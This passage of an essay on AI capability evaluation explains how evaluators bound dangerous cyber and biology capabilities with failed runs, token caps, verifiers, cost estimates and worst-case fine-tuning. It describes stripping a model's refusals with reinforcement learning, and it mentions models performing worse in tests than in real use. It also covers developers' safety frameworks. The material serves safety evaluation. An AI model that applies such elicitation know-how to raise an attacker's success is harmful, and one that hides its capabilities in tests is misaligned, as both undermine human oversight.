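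The number of attempts has to include those made by everyone the claim covers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk from the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage of an attack and the damage from each success. A claim about one person's ten attempts covers only a small part of that risk.

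Each extra assumption also lowers confidence in the whole claim. Suppose a claim depends on five assumptions, such as "the verifier works" and "attackers have no better scaffold", and each has a 95% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 77%. To guarantee 95% overall without relying on independence, each assumption needs a 99% chance of being true. Murray and colleagues describe this as a known problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

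### Six hundred failed runs

An evaluator can base a claim that a capability is out of reach on many failed attempts, the difficulty of checking candidates, the resources needed to succeed, or the failure of a more strongly elicited version of the model. Many failed attempts give the most exact limit, but only for the conditions tested.

To continue the invented example, suppose an evaluator runs the agent on the test network 600 times with 50 million tokens per run, and every run fails. At about $10 per run, the average AISI reported for that budget, the test costs $6,000. By the formula for a series of failures, the 95% upper limit is about 0.5% for one later attempt. For at least one success in ten later attempts, it is

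1 − 0.05^(10/600) ≈ 4.9%

The test could cost more than this, because AISI's average includes runs that succeeded early, and failed runs may continue to the cap. At $60 per run, just above AISI's maximum, the 600 runs would cost $36,000.

The limit covers one network, the tested scaffold and ten attempts. If 20 people each make ten attempts, the limit on the chance that any of them succeeds rises to 63%. If the evaluator wants the 4.9% limit to hold for 20 different networks at once, still with 95% confidence, they need about 1,200 failed runs on each network. At $10 per run, that costs $240,000 for all 20 networks.

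#### If the budget curve is still rising

A larger token budget can make the task feasible even if every run has failed so far. Suppose half of all runs would succeed within 400 million tokens, and the number of tokens needed follows a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of two. Only 0.13% of runs would succeed within 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who did 600 runs with that budget would see all of them fail about 44% of the time.

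| Cap per run | Success in one run | At least one success in ten runs | Cost of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | 0.13% | 1.3% | $100 |
| 100M | 2.3% | 21% | $200 |
| 200M | 16% | 82% | $400 |
| 400M | 50% | 99.9% | $800 |

These costs assume that the price of a run rises in proportion to the cap. The 4.9% limit is correct at 50 million tokens, but someone who spends $200 instead of $100 has a 21% chance of success.

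Because no run succeeded, the evaluator can't plot a success curve for this network. But they can plot how many stages of the attack each run completed, and how often the agent succeeded on easier networks. If either curve is still rising at the cap, the evaluator should test with a higher cap or state that the claim holds only up to 50 million tokens.

#### If someone builds a new checking tool

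The five-step chain in the first section succeeds in 0.24% of complete attempts. A model with that success rate would fail all 600 runs about 23% of the time. If someone then builds a checker that verifies each step without error, allowing up to four tries per step raises the success rate to about 25% without changing the model's weights. The 600 failures are still valid evidence about agents without the checker, but the claim that the capability is out of reach no longer covers an attacker who has it.

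### Candidates that nobody can check

If nobody can tell correct candidates from wrong ones, drawing more samples adds little. This structural argument is more convincing for laboratory work than for software exploits. However, it limits only what selection adds, and a model that succeeds 30% of the time on its first attempt is dangerous even without a verifier.

The argument also fails when a good enough checker becomes available, and the evaluator can calculate in advance how good it has to be. Suppose 0.1% of a model's proposed procedures work, and an actor can run only ten experiments. Testing procedures at random gives about a 1% chance of at least one success. An even chance requires about 6.7% of the tested procedures to work, so the checker has to multiply the odds that a procedure works by 72. A checker that accepts 90% of working procedures and 1.25% of the others would do this.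 The model would need to write only about 750 procedures to supply ten that pass.

An evaluator who relies on this argument should therefore measure how well current models and tools judge procedures whose outcomes are already known. The evaluator can state in the claim that it expires when the ratio reaches 72.

### Success that costs too much

An economic claim is that success is possible but costs more than the actor can pay. If each run costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c/p. After m failures and no success, the upper limit on p is about 3/m, so with 95% confidence

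cost per success ≥ c × m / 3

The right-hand side is a third of what the evaluator spent, so the $6,000 test above shows only that a success costs at least about $2,000. To show from failures alone that a success costs more than $1 million, the evaluator would have to spend about $3 million.

Even if an estimate of the expected cost is correct, an actor who can pay only a tenth of it still has about a 10% chance of success. When the estimate is an average over several tasks, some of them may cost much less, as some of the Erdős conjectures did.

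Falling prices give every economic claim an expiry date. If a success costs c₀ dollars today, the actor has B dollars and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the actor can afford the expected cost after

log(c₀/B) / log r years

Suppose c₀ is $200,000 and B is $10,000. If prices fall 73-fold a year, as Ruiloba Portilla estimates, the cost will drop from c₀ to B in 8.4 months. His other estimates give between 3.5 and 10.9 months. The claim should expire after 3.5 months, the shortest of these estimates, unless the evaluator has better price data for the task.

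If the price per token only halved each year and nothing else changed, the claim would last 4.3 years. But the cost per task can fall at a different rate, because a better model may need fewer tokens for the same task. A cheap model may also not succeed at all. For example, AISI's estimated prices for a run on its cyber range differ by a factor of 71 between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but neither model finished the range, so we can't calculate a cost per success from these prices. An economic claim has to use the cost per success and include the cheapest model that can do the task.

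### A stronger version that also fails

A fourth approach is to strengthen the model, then show that it still performs no better than a reference system already judged to be below the dangerous level. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, where they work. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and millions of dollars for compute, but could not train such a model from scratch.

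The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with harmful requests, which reduced refusals to almost zero. They then trained one version to do biology tasks with a web browser and another to do capture-the-flag tasks with a terminal and a browser. They mainly compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability, the level at which it requires safeguards before release. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

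In biology, the strengthened model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and below it on the others. On four external tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average. Most of the improvement over the original gpt-oss came from removing refusals and from browsing. Taking a majority vote over several answers did not improve the score on the test where the researchers tried it.

Browsing gave little help with the cyber tasks. Wallace and colleagues blocked sites with published solutions, and 74% of the time the agent did not try to browse. Browsing turned up information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time. The strengthened model scored below o3 on the capture-the-flag tasks, and every model scored zero on the simulated networks without hints. Other methods, including choosing among several actions at each step, added at most four percentage points.

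The result is good evidence that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 under these conditions, because most differences in the setup helped gpt-oss. But the conclusion that gpt-oss was below the High level also depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. If the tests of o3 missed a capability, the conclusion about gpt-oss could be wrong too. The simulated networks add little to the comparison because both models scored zero on them, so we can't tell which was closer to success.

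The strengthened version was not a true worst case either. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also extended a fitted curve to estimate that 367 attempts per task would raise coverage on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks to 75%. They think a well-resourced attacker with a private copy of the target could make that many attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter an attack on a live system. The number of attempts and the risk of detection therefore belong in a comparative claim too.

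A comparison with models already available can also miss a series of small increases in risk, so Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well.

### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that tests should approximate what the expected attacker could get from the model, using its highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should include fine-tuning. If a model may perform worse in tests than in real use, OpenAI proposes finding an elicitation method that overcomes this or using a conservative upper bound.

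The framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability. OpenAI commits to reassess its evaluations as techniques improve, and to test again when a significant change, such as enabling fine-tuning, makes an earlier report inapplicable. But if OpenAI fine-tunes or distils a model from one below the High level, the new model ordinarily needs no extra safeguards unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. The reinforcement learning experiments in the previous section suggest caution about this exemption, because a model with no recorded successes can succeed often after further training.

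The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to take inference into account. *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes how OpenAI applies the code and California's law. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" but does not say how large they are. It has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, and it records foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold. These are one company's methods, so a reviewer should check another developer's claim against the code itself.

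The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained each risk. Anthropic presents this as a standard for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it regardless of what competitors do. The policy's main sections set no numerical margin and no elicitation standard as specific as OpenAI's. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A May 2025 version of the policy allowed deployment without stronger safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

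The requirements in these policies have been difficult to meet in practice. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it found that some evaluations had left out best-of-N selection or step-by-step reasoning. Its policy had also included a sixfold buffer for further scaling, but with its methods the company could not confidently predict whether a model was within that buffer. In February 2026, the company reported that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and more subjective.

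OpenAI first thought that GPT-6 Astra might reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. Within weeks, after further evaluations, it concluded that the model did, as its *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting its framework by then, so a reviewer has to check which version applies.

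### How wide the margin should be

A wide margin leaves room for the improvements attackers can keep making to their methods after the test ends. AISI found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets, so earlier testing practices quickly became inadequate. Several improvements can also combine, as retrieval and voting did on MMLU. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw the weights if the margin turns out to be too small.

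The objection is that allowing for unlimited hypothetical elicitation makes it impossible to claim that any capability is out of reach. Someone can always imagine a better prompt, a perfect step checker or a billion more attempts. If evaluators had to rule all of these out, every model would count as dangerous and the tests would not help anyone decide where to apply safeguards. Safeguards also use resources; Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead.

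OpenAI's two principles, taken literally, lead to the same problem. If every elicitation result is only a lower bound, and a model counts as crossing any threshold that the company can't rule out, no model could ever pass. An evaluator can apply both principles only by limiting the claim to a specified actor, set of resources and period.

A claim that expires sooner needs a much smaller margin for falling costs. In the invented example, $100 buys ten attempts today. If costs fall by a factor of 73 a year, it will buy about 20 attempts in two months and 85 in six. The claim in the table allows for only ten attempts, so it has no such margin. By the end of its two months, the upper limit that the 600 failures put on the actor's chance of success will have risen from 4.9% to about 9.5%. Keeping the limit at 4.9% takes about 1,200 failures for a two-month claim ($12,000 at today's prices) and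 5,100 for a six-month claim ($51,000).

This calculation covers cheaper attempts with the same model. Part of the fall in costs comes from better models, which need their own tests. To account for new scaffolds and checking tools, the evaluator can include the strongest already in use and build plausible improvements, such as a step checker. The claim should list possible improvements that nobody has built as conditions for re-testing, unless there is specific evidence that an attacker could build them before the claim expires.

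### A reviewer's checklist

1. Write the claim as one sentence that includes all ten parts. Return it to the evaluator if any are missing.
2. Run a known correct solution through the verifier, and check some of the answers it rejected.
3. Read a sample of the failed runs. Remove refusals, software crashes and other invalid attempts from the count, then recalculate the limit.
4. Multiply the number of actors by the attempts each can make before the claim expires. Check that the limit covers the total.
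5. Find out why the runs stopped, and look for progress near the token cap. Ask for a higher cap or a narrower claim if progress continues.
6. List the intermediate results that a program could check. Ask for a test with such a checker if one exists or would be easy to build.
7. Supply the most useful documents by hand and see whether the failures continue.
8. Compare the elicitation with what the named actor could do. If the weights will be public, this includes fine-tuning.
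9. For an economic claim, recalculate the cost per success with current prices and the cheapest capable model.
10. For a comparative claim, review the evidence about the reference model and discard tests on which both models score zero.
11. Confirm who will repeat the test, by what date, and which new models, tools or documents require an earlier repeat.
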